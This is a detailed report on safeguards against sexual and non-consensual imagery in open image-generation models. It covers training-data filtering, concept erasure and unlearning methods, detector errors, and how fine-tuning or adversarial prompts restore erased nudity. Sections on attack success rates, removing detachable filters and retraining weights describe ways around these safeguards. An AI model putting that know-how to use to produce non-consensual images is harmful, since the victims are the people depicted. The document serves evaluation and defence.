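Stability AI had already tried filtering by nudity a year before the Stanford report. Its first Stable Diffusion models learned from LAION data that included pornography, but the company removed the sexual images for version 2.0, released in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that founder Emad Mostaque cited recombination as the reason, saying that an open model could contain children or sexual content, but not both.

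According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers trained version 2.0 with a very low cut-off of 0.1 on LAION's score. This removed a great many ordinary pictures of people, and the model became worse at drawing people. Users protested, and some accused the company of censorship. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the filter flagged every other classical painting.

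In December the company trained the model further with the filter's threshold raised to 0.98. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) attributes better anatomy and hands to the looser filter, though the extra training may account for some of the improvement. LAION's later work casts doubt on the company's claim that this filter still removed adult content. If a cut-off of 0.45 was needed to remove most sexual images, one of 0.98 must have let many through. Creţu and colleagues note that researchers got sexually explicit images from the version 2 models.

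Even so, few people used the version 2 models for that. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share models and images, for three terms linked to nudity. They found at least 179,345 results for the version 1 models and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. They call this an empirical success for data filtering.

The site's model counts suggest a more modest success. It listed 37,075 adapted models for sexual content based on version 1 and 186 based on version 2, a 199-fold difference. But version 2 was unpopular for other uses too. Kamachee and colleagues give the ratio of sexual to other models as 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which implies about 76,000 other models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. Most of the gap therefore reflects version 2's low overall adoption. Relative to other models, sexual models were about two and a half times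 less common for version 2 than for version 1.

Filtering may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity, since some users said they had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. Stability AI also drove people away by switching to a text encoder trained on LAION's data. That data contained fewer celebrities and artists than the old encoder's data, so familiar names stopped working in prompts. This meant the company had accidentally done some filtering by identity as well. Nobody can tell from download figures how much each change contributed to the unpopularity.

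Version 1 also remained available, and many people who wanted sexual images kept using it. The filter therefore probably had a much smaller effect on the total amount of abuse than on version 2.

### Developers' choices and later misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue in their December 2025 study that the same pattern is repeating with video. They counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in general and sexual forums and collections. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the results in general Reddit forums and 40% in sexual ones. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 24% and 46%. Other models hardly appeared in the sexual forums.

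Kamachee and colleagues then read the developers' technical reports. Four of the ten developers mentioned filtering their training data, none in more than a paragraph. One of the four, Wan's developer, reported scoring all its training data for inappropriate content and filtering it, but gave no details. The researchers infer from Wan's popularity that the filter was weak. They wrote to all ten developers for more information and received one short reply.

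The study concludes that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they publish a model's weights without effectively filtering sexual content or adding other lasting safeguards. The argument is plausible, but the figures can't show how much of the misuse filtering would have prevented. People also choose a video model because it is good, free or easy to run. SeedVR2, whose developers reported no filtering, had no results in the sexual forums. The counts also include lawful pornography, which the study uses as a stand-in for non-consensual images. Kamachee and colleagues say they could not analyse the link between safeguards and harm directly because developers disclose so little.

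Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's filtering helps even while unfiltered models remain available, because small obstacles deter casual users and many people who make these images are teenagers. They compare it to online piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14% even though determined users could still find the files. The comparison supports filtering the training data of new models, especially as older models become outdated, but it is weaker while an unfiltered model of similar quality is just as easy to find.

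Legislators can also give developers a reason to filter. Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against them.

### What filtering costs

Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed that a strict nudity filter can make a model worse at generating pictures of clothed people. A model learns how shoulders, hips and hands fit together from pictures of bodies, and a classifier set to a low threshold discards many harmless pictures, such as those of beachgoers and athletes.

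Removing sexual images can harm a model's depiction of people from some countries more than others. For each of many countries, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) examined the 100 pictures in a LAION dataset that best matched a caption about bodies from that country. On average 22% were nude, but for Japan the figure was over 90%. A perfect nudity filter would therefore leave 78 pictures for an average country but fewer than ten for Japan, leaving the model much less to learn from. If the pictures stay in, the model tends to sexualise people from countries with a high share of nude pictures.

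Filtering out images of children had side effects too. In the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, one filtered model produced fewer recognisable playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in its data had contained children. Requests for a mother produced older women. A more precise filter removed some of these effects on one dataset but introduced new ones on the other. Standard measures of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who checks only those could easily miss these effects.

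Filtering out sexual images also removes artistic and medical ones. A classifier that detects exposed breasts will tend to flag Renaissance paintings, breastfeeding guides and photographs of skin disease. Adults can no longer make lawful erotic images, at least with the base model. Mostaque told critics of the filtering that they could train the model further on whatever they needed. That is a fair answer for a hospital with its own pictures and technical staff, but less so for an illustrator. Abusers can also train the model further, which is the safeguard's main weakness.

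### What developers disclose

To judge a filter, an outsider would need to know which classifier and threshold the developer used, how many of the sexual images in a hand-checked sample the filter caught, and how many probably remain in the training data. Developers rarely publish this information. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on two recent image models, each describe their sexual-content filter in a single sentence.

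| Release | What its developer published about filtering sexual images |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (2022) | The classifier and the threshold |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | The thresholds and the share of links removed |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | That it used "filtered publicly available data" |
| Wan 2.1 (2025) | That it filtered all its data by score |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | That a filter excludes sexual, violent and other offensive content |
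| HiDream-O1-Image (2026) | That an existing classifier removes inappropriate images |
| MONET (2026) | The detectors, how the developers set the thresholds, and one detector's score for every image |
| FLUX.2 (2026) | That it filters several categories of nudity and pornography, and known abuse images |

The two datasets are documented in much more detail than the recent models, and Stability AI disclosed more in 2022 than in 2024. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that developers have become secretive partly because of the scrutiny that LAION faced. If so, Thiel's discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B, which was possible only because the dataset was public, perversely helped push developers to reveal less about their own data.

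EU law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The template asks only for a general description of how the provider removes illegal content. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for its model FLUX 3, describes a collection of more than a billion images as "safety-filtered". It says the company follows applicable laws and best practices but gives no thresholds or error rates. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries, found that vague and incomplete information was a wider problem. A provider accused of breaking the EU's nudification ban would need better evidence than this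 to show that its filtering works.

Tests of the finished model can partly make up for missing information about the training data. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Cinder, tried nearly 4,000 requests on the FLUX.2 models and on other companies' open models. The FLUX.2 models produced prohibited images less than a tenth as often as the others. The company had filtered nudity from their training data, but filtering explains only part of the difference. Safety changes made after the initial training reduced failures by 77–98% compared with earlier versions, which had presumably learned from the same filtered data.

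## Concept erasure and unlearning in trained models

Filtering the dataset can't change a model that has already been trained, and training a new one is expensive. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 hours of processor time. A developer who discovers that a model makes convincing nudes can instead edit its weights, in some cases within a minute.

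### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines successful concept erasure through "concept risk", the probability that a model returns an image showing the concept when given a request from a particular set. After the edit, this risk should be low for requests that used to produce the concept, and the model should handle unrelated requests as before. These aims conflict because an aggressive edit spoils harmless images, while a cautious one leaves some wordings that still produce the concept.

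Strict unlearning is judged by a different standard. If a developer trained a model on a dataset D and now has to remove a part of it, F, such as one woman's photographs, the ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained from the start on D without F. This standard suits a demand to delete particular data, but it is poorly suited to removing nudity, because a model may have learned that concept from a large and unknown part of its training data, as Gandikota and colleagues point out. Nobody can then say exactly what F contains.

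A model with nudity erased can produce fewer nudes than one trained on filtered data and still store much more knowledge of how to draw them. On 4,703 test prompts, an automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. After Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity from version 1.4, it produced only 134 such images. Version 2.0 is a rough stand-in for a model that never saw nudes, since its filter was imperfect and it used a different text encoder. Still, the lower count after erasure makes sense, because filtering only reduces what a model learns about nudity, while erasure trains it to avoid nudity.

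### Training the denoiser away from a concept

The method behind that result, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the model's own knowledge of nudity as the teaching material. The developer copies the denoiser, freezes one copy and trains the other towards this target:

ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε_θ*(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_θ*(xₜ, c, t) − ε_θ*(xₜ, t)]

- xₜ is a partly denoised picture at step t.
- c is the text that names the concept to erase.
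- θ* stands for the weights of the frozen copy, and θ for those of the copy in training.
- ε is a denoiser's estimate of the noise in the picture. The estimate takes the text into account where c appears in the brackets and ignores it where c is missing.
- η sets the strength of the erasure.

The term in square brackets is how much the text changes the frozen model's estimate. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen model estimates 0.50 without the text and 0.62 with it, a rise of 0.12. With η = 1, the new model learns to output 0.38 when given the text, which is 0.12 below the estimate without the text. With η = 3, it learns to output 0.14. After training, a request for the concept pushes the picture away from it.

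The formula comes from a simple aim. If P_θ*(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, and P_θ*(c|x) is how strongly that model associates x with the concept, the new model should follow

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η

so that a picture becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept.

The developer also has to choose which weights to train. The prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers, which respond to particular words, so training only these layers suits removing something a prompt names, such as an artist. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so to remove it Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers, which affect the picture whatever words are in the prompt.

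Stronger erasure (a higher η) does more damage to the model's other images. In the team's tests, η = 1 removed 83% of the nudity and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%. Some concepts were only partly erased. After the team erased churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building.

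Gandikota and colleagues concluded that erasure makes a model's weights safe to distribute, since users have no filter to switch off. That is an advantage over a packaged filter, but users can still train the weights further, which may restore the erased ability.

### Calculating new attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation. Their method, UCE, changes only two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers. Each word of a request reaches these layers as a list of numbers, c. One matrix turns c into a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word applies, and the other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. For each matrix, UCE looks for the new version W that minimises

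Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

E is the set of concepts to change, P is the set to preserve, and W_old is the original matrix. The target vᵢ* is the output that the developer wants in place of the original one. For nudity, the developer sets it to the output for an empty prompt, so that the model treats the word roughly as if the user had written nothing. The first sum measures how far the edit falls short of these targets, and the second measures the damage to the concepts in P.

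Because both sums consist of squared errors, the problem has an exact solution, much like fitting a straight line to points:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can apply this in under a minute, but the second bracket has no inverse if the lists contain too few concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an additional term in the UCE objective that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

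However, *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a term that holds the matrix close to its old version stops the edited output from fully matching the replacement. For a single concept, their formula makes the new output a weighted average, with weight s/(s + 1) on the replacement and 1/(s + 1) on the original, where s is the squared length of the concept's list of numbers. When s is 9, a tenth of the original signal remains. Chen and colleagues argue that complicated prompts can amplify such remnants until nudity reappears.

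ErasePro requires an exact match and, among the matrices that achieve it, chooses the one closest to the original. It also spreads the change over many layers, starting in the text encoder, because large changes in the denoiser's attention layers harm image quality more.

UCE also degrades image quality when it erases too many concepts. FID, a standard quality measure, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Gandikota and colleagues found that FID rose only from 14.5 to 15.1 after they erased 100 artists' styles, but reached 72.4 after 500, even though the edit explicitly preserved hundreds of other artists' styles.

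### Steering activations during generation

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it works on a particular picture. Steering methods change these numbers during generation and leave the weights alone. *ActErase*, by Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), works as follows:

1. The developer runs the model on requests that contain the concept and on harmless ones, and records the activations.
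2. A program compares the recordings and marks the activations that matter for both kinds of request but matter more when the concept is present.
3. Whenever the model generates a picture, the program replaces the marked activations with averages from the harmless requests.

The replacement step is

x_new = M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where x holds the current activations, x_avg holds the harmless averages, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. M is a mask containing a 1 for each marked activation and a 0 for the others, so unmarked activations pass through unchanged.

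On the same 4,703 prompts, the detector found six exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, down from 665. FID improved slightly, from 17.0 to 16.7, but the pictures matched their captions a little less well. Steering can also work on newer models. *SHIFT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1 and reports a clear trade-off between steering strength and picture quality.

These are among the best figures for any kind of erasure, but steering protects an open-weight release least. The steering program runs beside the model, so a user can leave it out, as they can a packaged filter. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) excludes methods with detachable modules from its comparison for this reason. A company that hosts its own model doesn't have this problem and could use steering as one more runtime safeguard.

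### How researchers measure success

I2P is a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote and that are unusually likely to produce nudity, violence or other inappropriate images. Many of them don't ask for nudity. Researchers usually run NudeNet, a nudity detector, on the generated images and count the exposed body parts.

To check that the model still works, researchers generate pictures from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then calculate FID and a CLIP score, which measures how well each picture matches its caption. These scores can miss the damage that matters most, since a model could score well on street scenes and kitchens after becoming useless for illustrating swimwear or breastfeeding advice. COCO contains no nudity, which may explain why ESD's FID was slightly better than the original model's.

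Damage of that kind is likely. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts and found much more harm to closely related concepts than to random ones. The result also depended on what replaced the erased concept. A distant substitute suppressed the erased concept more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts, while a substitute that overlapped with the erased concept left too much of it in place.

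Researchers also measure how well erasure holds up against reworded requests. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that related requests in different words can reactivate an erased concept, especially when the erasure depended on particular prompts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberately difficult requests that still produce the concept.

### What ErasePro's figures show

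Chen and colleagues compared a cautious and an aggressive version of ErasePro with UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report a separate count for each body part. The middle column of the table totals only the counts for female breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses, which are closer to what the laws cover.

| Model | All exposed parts | Intimate parts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,234 | 495 | 26.06 |
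| UCE | 372 | 124 | 27.94 |
| ErasePro, cautious | 224 | 94 | 27.33 |
| ErasePro, aggressive | 180 | 61 | 29.64 |

UCE removed 70% of the exposed body parts. The aggressive version of ErasePro removed 85% but reduced image quality the most. The cautious version removed more than UCE and preserved image quality better, so an improved method can increase safety without a matching loss of quality.

More than half of the original 1,234 detections were armpits, bellies and feet, which no law discussed here treats as intimate. Leaving them out changes the ranking. Concept ablation, an older fine-tuning method in the same test, left 291 exposed parts in total, far more than the aggressive version of ErasePro, because ErasePro covered up more armpits and feet. But concept ablation left only 59 intimate parts exposed, compared with 61 for ErasePro.

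The 61 remaining detections mean that at most 1.3% of the prompts produced an image showing an intimate part. That would be a good result for ordinary users who didn't ask for nudity, but it indicates little about what someone trying to get nudity could produce.

Counts from different papers are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues ran UCE on the same prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted 182 exposed body parts, half as many as Chen and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' count for the original model was also about half as high, so the share removed was similar, at 73%. UCE's developers had reported only a 49% reduction in images that the detector classed as nude. A provider that cites a single percentage as evidence of an adequate safeguard should therefore disclose the model, the prompts and the detector settings.

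### Why detectors mislead

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *VisualErase* that NudeNet can be unreliable on erased models. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then attacked the resulting model with optimised prompts. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but a stricter evaluation found no recognisable intimate anatomy in any of them. NudeNet had flagged men's torsos, covered people, armour, puppets and blurred patches that looked like censorship.

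Erasure makes such mistakes more common because a model with nudity erased often produces something close to a nude, such as a body with a smear where the breasts would be. If a detector was trained on ordinary photographs, its training data probably included few pictures like that.

The results depend heavily on the prompts and the evaluator. With standard prompts for nudity, the original model scored 94.1% and UCE 24.6% under NudeNet, but 35.6% and 0% under the stricter evaluator. Chen and colleagues, using different prompts and a third classifier, found nudity in 99% of UCE's pictures.

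Xiang and colleagues' evaluator combines NudeNet's confidence with a vision-language model's answers to two questions about the picture. On 83 pictures labelled by people, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 that showed nudity (21%). The team chose the thresholds on these same pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Even so, the result of zero out of 118 is fairly informative. If two of the 118 pictures had shown nudity, an evaluator with a 21% miss rate would have missed both only about 4% of the time.

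The evaluator's definition of nudity is a bigger problem for legal purposes. Under that definition, a picture of someone in underwear counts as a successful erasure. That roughly fits the EU ban but not English law, under which such a picture can show an intimate state. A model could score 0% on this test and still make images that fall under the creation offence.

*VisualErase* also tests whether erasure removes a model's ability to draw a concept or only the connection between the concept and certain words. The test uses a probe developed by Xiang and colleagues that involves no text. By their stricter evaluator, the probe recovered nudity in 42.4% of cases from the original model and in 39.0% to 47.5% of cases from models treated with eight earlier erasure methods. By this measure, the erased models had kept nearly all of their ability, although several of the methods had reduced the success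 of text attacks to almost nothing.

Their own method scored 0%. It trains on 109 pairs of pictures, each a nude and the same scene with clothes added by an editing program. The denoiser learns to estimate the difference between the noisy nude and the clothed version, rather than the noise added to the nude, so subtracting its estimate dresses the person. Training is done both with and without text. FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5. This is strong evidence that deeper erasure is possible, but the same team designed both the probe and the defence, and NudeNet still flagged 19.5% of the cases. Other researchers need to try different probes before a developer can rely on the 0% result.

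### Results on newer models

Most of these results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image together in shared attention layers, and many older erasure methods are incompatible with them. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that UCE works on any design with linear cross-attention projections. It also reports that another method, which can erase up to 100 concepts from a diffusion model, doesn't work on models that generate a picture piece by piece.

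Farashah and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only the text encoder, which turns the request into numbers before the image network uses it. With a language model's help, they wrote 250 pairs of prompts, each containing an explicit description and a clothed version of the same scene. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the two kinds of encoding apart, while the text encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the encodings of clothed scenes close to their original values. The training takes seconds.

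They also prove a bound that explains the design:

risk on explicit requests ≤ risk on harmless requests + ½ · d

Here d measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two sets of encodings. If no classifier can tell them apart, explicit requests are no more likely than harmless ones to produce nudity. The bound covers only the kinds of request the developer anticipated, so an attacker may find wordings it does not cover.

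On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, TEA reduced the average success rate of three sets of attack prompts from 42.8% to 7.5%. The two rival methods reduced it only to about 25%, but TEA's pictures were modestly worse on both quality measures. The edited encoders also lowered all three attack rates on FLUX.1-dev without further training.

Other papers on FLUX report similar counts of exposed body parts before erasure. *EraseAnything++* (2026) counts 605 for FLUX.1-dev on its nudity test, and also extends erasure to a video model. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) counts 602 for a faster version of FLUX.1, and reports the strongest nudity erasure among the methods it compares on that model.

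TEA's 7.5% is a large improvement, but about one attack prompt in 13 still worked. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a user would have a 95% chance of at least one success within 39 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and NudeNet's false alarms may have inflated the figure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older model usually used for testing, TEA's rate was 1.1%, so good results there may not carry over fully to the models people now use.

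Changing only the text encoder also leaves the image network able to generate nudity, so the safeguard depends on the user keeping the edited encoder. A hosted service can control which encoder is used, but the publisher of a downloadable model can't.

### A nude body and a particular face

Nude pictures of invented adults are generally lawful, and so are ordinary pictures of a particular politician. The creation offence applies when someone makes a nude picture of that politician without the politician's consent. A developer using erasure to prevent this has to decide which concept to erase.

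Erasing faces works only for people the developer can list. Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase ten celebrities at once, after which a detector recognised them in less than 1% of pictures. But the share of other celebrities it recognised fell from 89.8% with the original model to 82.6%. Chatthee and colleagues write that erasing even one person, Barack Obama, can damage pictures of Will Smith, and they consider protecting such closely related people an unsolved problem for existing methods. Since erasing ten faces already reduces accuracy for others, erasing everyone who might object is unlikely to work.

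Most victims aren't celebrities, and a developer can't list private people in advance. *PIU* (2026) studies how to remove identities from models that take a person's identity as an input, and describes how to apply the UCE calculation to them. The developer still has to know whom to remove, so protecting a schoolgirl this way would require someone to collect images of her face first.

The developer could try to erase only the combination of nudity and a face. In *Receler* (2023), "compositional concept erasure" means combining several erasers so that a model loses each concept. Applying it here would remove both nudity and the face, rather than only their combination.

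The mathematics of UCE shows why the combination is hard to isolate. Suppose that a represents nudity, b represents a face, and the request for both is simply a + b. If the new matrix W preserves the outputs for a and for b, it must also preserve the output for their sum, because

W(a + b) = Wa + Wb = W_old(a + b)

This doesn't prove the task impossible, because real text encoders do more than add words together and fine-tuning isn't limited to linear changes. But an edit would have to block one combination without weakening the others.

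A general rule against nudes of real people is also hard to enforce through erasure. Erasure can remove a concept that has a recognisable appearance or description, such as a nude body or Van Gogh's style, but no appearance or description distinguishes real people who have not agreed to be depicted from everyone else.

Researchers could at least measure how far a combination can be erased. As Creţu and colleagues did for filtering, they could use a harmless substitute, such as a consenting volunteer wearing a red hat. After a successful edit, the model could still draw the volunteer, and red hats on other people, but not the volunteer in a red hat. *VisualErase* and *TEA* test nudity and celebrities separately, so neither measures this.

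The remaining option is to erase nudity altogether, which protects celebrities and private people alike. Like filtering out nudity, this also blocks lawful pictures, and the edit may affect other things the model generates. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that a nude picture used for erasure usually contains a face too, so a careless method can damage the model's ability to generate faces as well as nudity. Its method isolates the visual features of nudity before training on them.

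Even this option needs more evidence for image editors, which pose the greatest risk to private people. All the nudity results above come from models that generate pictures from text. An editor starts with a photograph of the victim that already shows her pose, build and skin tone, so the model has less to generate. Training on clothed versions of the same person, as Xiang and colleagues do, looks promising for editors, but a provider would have to test it on photographs of consenting adults before relying on it.

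## What fine-tuning does to each safeguard

A developer can publish an image model that refuses to make nudes or seems unable to, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Relearning is the return of an erased or filtered ability after such training. Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard survives. Researchers usually measure it in training pictures or in training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights. A safeguard that fails after 20 steps takes almost no effort to defeat, while defeating one that lasted as long as the original training would be about as hard as building a new model.

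Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suspect that perfect resistance is impossible. Image models are good at learning new things from a few examples, and an abuser can teach them nudity the same way. A safeguard should therefore be judged by how much work it adds for the abuser.

### Why an erased concept can come back

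Erasure often leaves a model's visual knowledge in place and only stops prompts from reaching it. One version of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), for example, retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which words influence the picture. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), this breaks the link between a concept's name and its appearance but doesn't alter the visual knowledge stored in other weights. Later training therefore only has to repair that link for the model to produce the concept again.

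Tests that bypass the text support this account. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) found that the visual features of an erased concept remained in models that had blocked adversarial prompts. The text-free probe by Xiang and colleagues found the same for nudity. Language models behave similarly. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes hundreds of small experiments in which almost every unlearning method appeared to work, but further training typically restored the lost knowledge immediately. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because simple unlearning makes the relevant parts of the network dormant.

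This also explains how training on unrelated pictures can undo an erasure. Each step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the new pictures. If that direction overlaps with the one that would restore the erased concept, the step undoes a little of the erasure too. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, prove a version of this for a simplified, linear diffusion model:

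size of the gradient in the erased concept's directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

The gradient is the correction that training calculates from the model's error before it changes any weights. As in the noise formula for diffusion models, αₜ is the share of the picture that remains at step t, and γ measures the overlap between the directions of the new training and those of the erased concept. This bound is largest when the picture is mostly noise, but in the same simplified model, heavy noise also limits how far the weights then move.

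Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because γ is the smallest overlap among all the directions of the new training. If even one direction has nothing to do with the erased concept, γ is zero and the bound does not guarantee any return. The proof helps explain how a concept can return, but only experiments can show how much of it does.

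### How much deliberate retraining each safeguard survives

**A filter in separate code** has no tamper resistance, because a user can leave it out without training anything. *HOSE* (2026) groups such filters with training-data cleaning and calls both "surface-level patches". The description fits filters, but data cleaning affects what the weights contain, so nobody can switch it off.

**Refusal training.** The evidence comes from language models. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues report in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that these models become particularly vulnerable after further training, and examine whether the original safety data contributes. If the model trained to refuse is separate from the network that generates the image, a user may be able to bypass the refusal without any retraining.

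**Concept erasure.** Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 fine-tuning steps on harmful images largely restored a model's ability to make them. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports reversing leading methods that erase by fine-tuning. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) tested ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and petrol pumps. After the erasure method ESD had removed an object, a classifier recognised it in 1.3% of pictures on average. Brief retraining with an adapter raised that to 45.5%.

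Nudity returned less completely in the same study. On a test of 251 prompts, retraining brought exposed body parts back to about 40% of their number in the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erasure partly succeeded, but a model that produces this much nudity is still usable for abuse.

**Dataset filtering.** Filtering will probably last longer than erasure, because fine-tuning can revive a concept that a model learned and was then trained to avoid, but a well-filtered model never learned it. The best evidence is again about text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. They did more than ten times better than models with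 safeguards added after training, and the filtering did no observed damage to unrelated abilities.

The 10,000 steps for filtering and the 20 for erased image models can't be meaningfully compared as a ratio, because they come from different kinds of model, with different amounts of data in each step. Filtering may still be more durable than erasure in image models, but there are several reasons to doubt that its advantage would be as large.

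Knowledge about biological threats consists of many separate facts. A language model that has never read a laboratory procedure can't work it out from grammar and general chemistry, so somebody has to teach it each part. Nudity is closer to a single visual concept, and an image model trained on swimwear, sport and faces has already learned most of the related concepts. Creţu and colleagues found that image models could often produce a combination of concepts that had been filtered out of their training data, with no further training. Suitable pictures are also far easier to find than 300 million tokens of specialist text.

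O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the request, for example through a search tool. This weakness matters even more for image editors, because the photograph in every request supplies the victim's face, pose and build.

The direct evidence on images is limited but discouraging. Pan, Gao and colleagues write in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious training can still make image models harmful after either unlearning or data cleaning. Civitai users adapted Stable Diffusion 2 to produce sexual content, which shows that people could retrain a model built on filtered data, but not how hard this was compared with retraining a model after concept erasure. Researchers could test the difference by filtering a harmless concept from one model's training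 data, erasing it from an otherwise identical model after training, and counting the steps each needs to learn it back.

### When the new training is harmless

Fine-tuning also has legitimate uses, such as helping illustrators keep a character consistent or shops show their own products. Li, Gu and colleagues tested how such training affects models from which developers had removed sexual content. They trained each model for 200 steps on one of two collections of harmless pictures, DreamBench++ and a selection from DiffusionDB, then ran prompts that tend to produce sexual images. The table, which includes the team's own method, ResAlign, gives the share of pictures in which a detector found sexual content.

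| Model | Before new training | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no erasure | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

SafeGen lost nearly all its effect on both collections after fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn appeared to work very well at first, but on the second collection its rate of detected nudity rose sixteenfold, to within seven percentage points of the rate for a model with no erasure. The exact rates are uncertain because the detector, NudeNet, makes mistakes on erased models. Such errors can't easily explain so large a rise, unless fine-tuning also made NudeNet less reliable.

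Suriyakumar and colleagues use the term "concept resurgence" for this return after further training. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion models, then trained the edited models on other material of the same general type. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, a detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of pictures before the new training and 95% afterwards. With EraseDiff, the figure rose from zero to 69%, and with Unified Concept Editing (UCE) it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

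UCE withstood fine-tuning well, but it is an incomplete safeguard because adversarial prompts can defeat it. When Farashah and colleagues used it to erase ten celebrities, prompts optimised with full access to the model brought them back in 76% of attempts. In their tests on nudity, three sets of adversarial prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn only 1.4% of the time, yet harmless training undid most of the erasure. Resistance to adversarial prompts is therefore a poor guide to resistance to further training, and vice versa.

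How well an erasure survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers the developer edited. Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned erased models in stages on pictures of other things, and recorded when a classifier again recognised the erased concept in at least 30% of the results. When ESD had changed the layers outside cross-attention, golf balls returned after 50 training pictures, and Van Gogh's style took longer. When ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers, golf balls took longer to return and Van Gogh's style never did. Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning broadly updates the weights outside cross-attention, but seldom happens to repair a specific link between a word and a picture.

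For nudity, ESD's developers chose to edit the layers outside cross-attention, but that version lasted less well in these tests. The experiment can't show whether nudity behaves like a golf ball, a painting style or neither.

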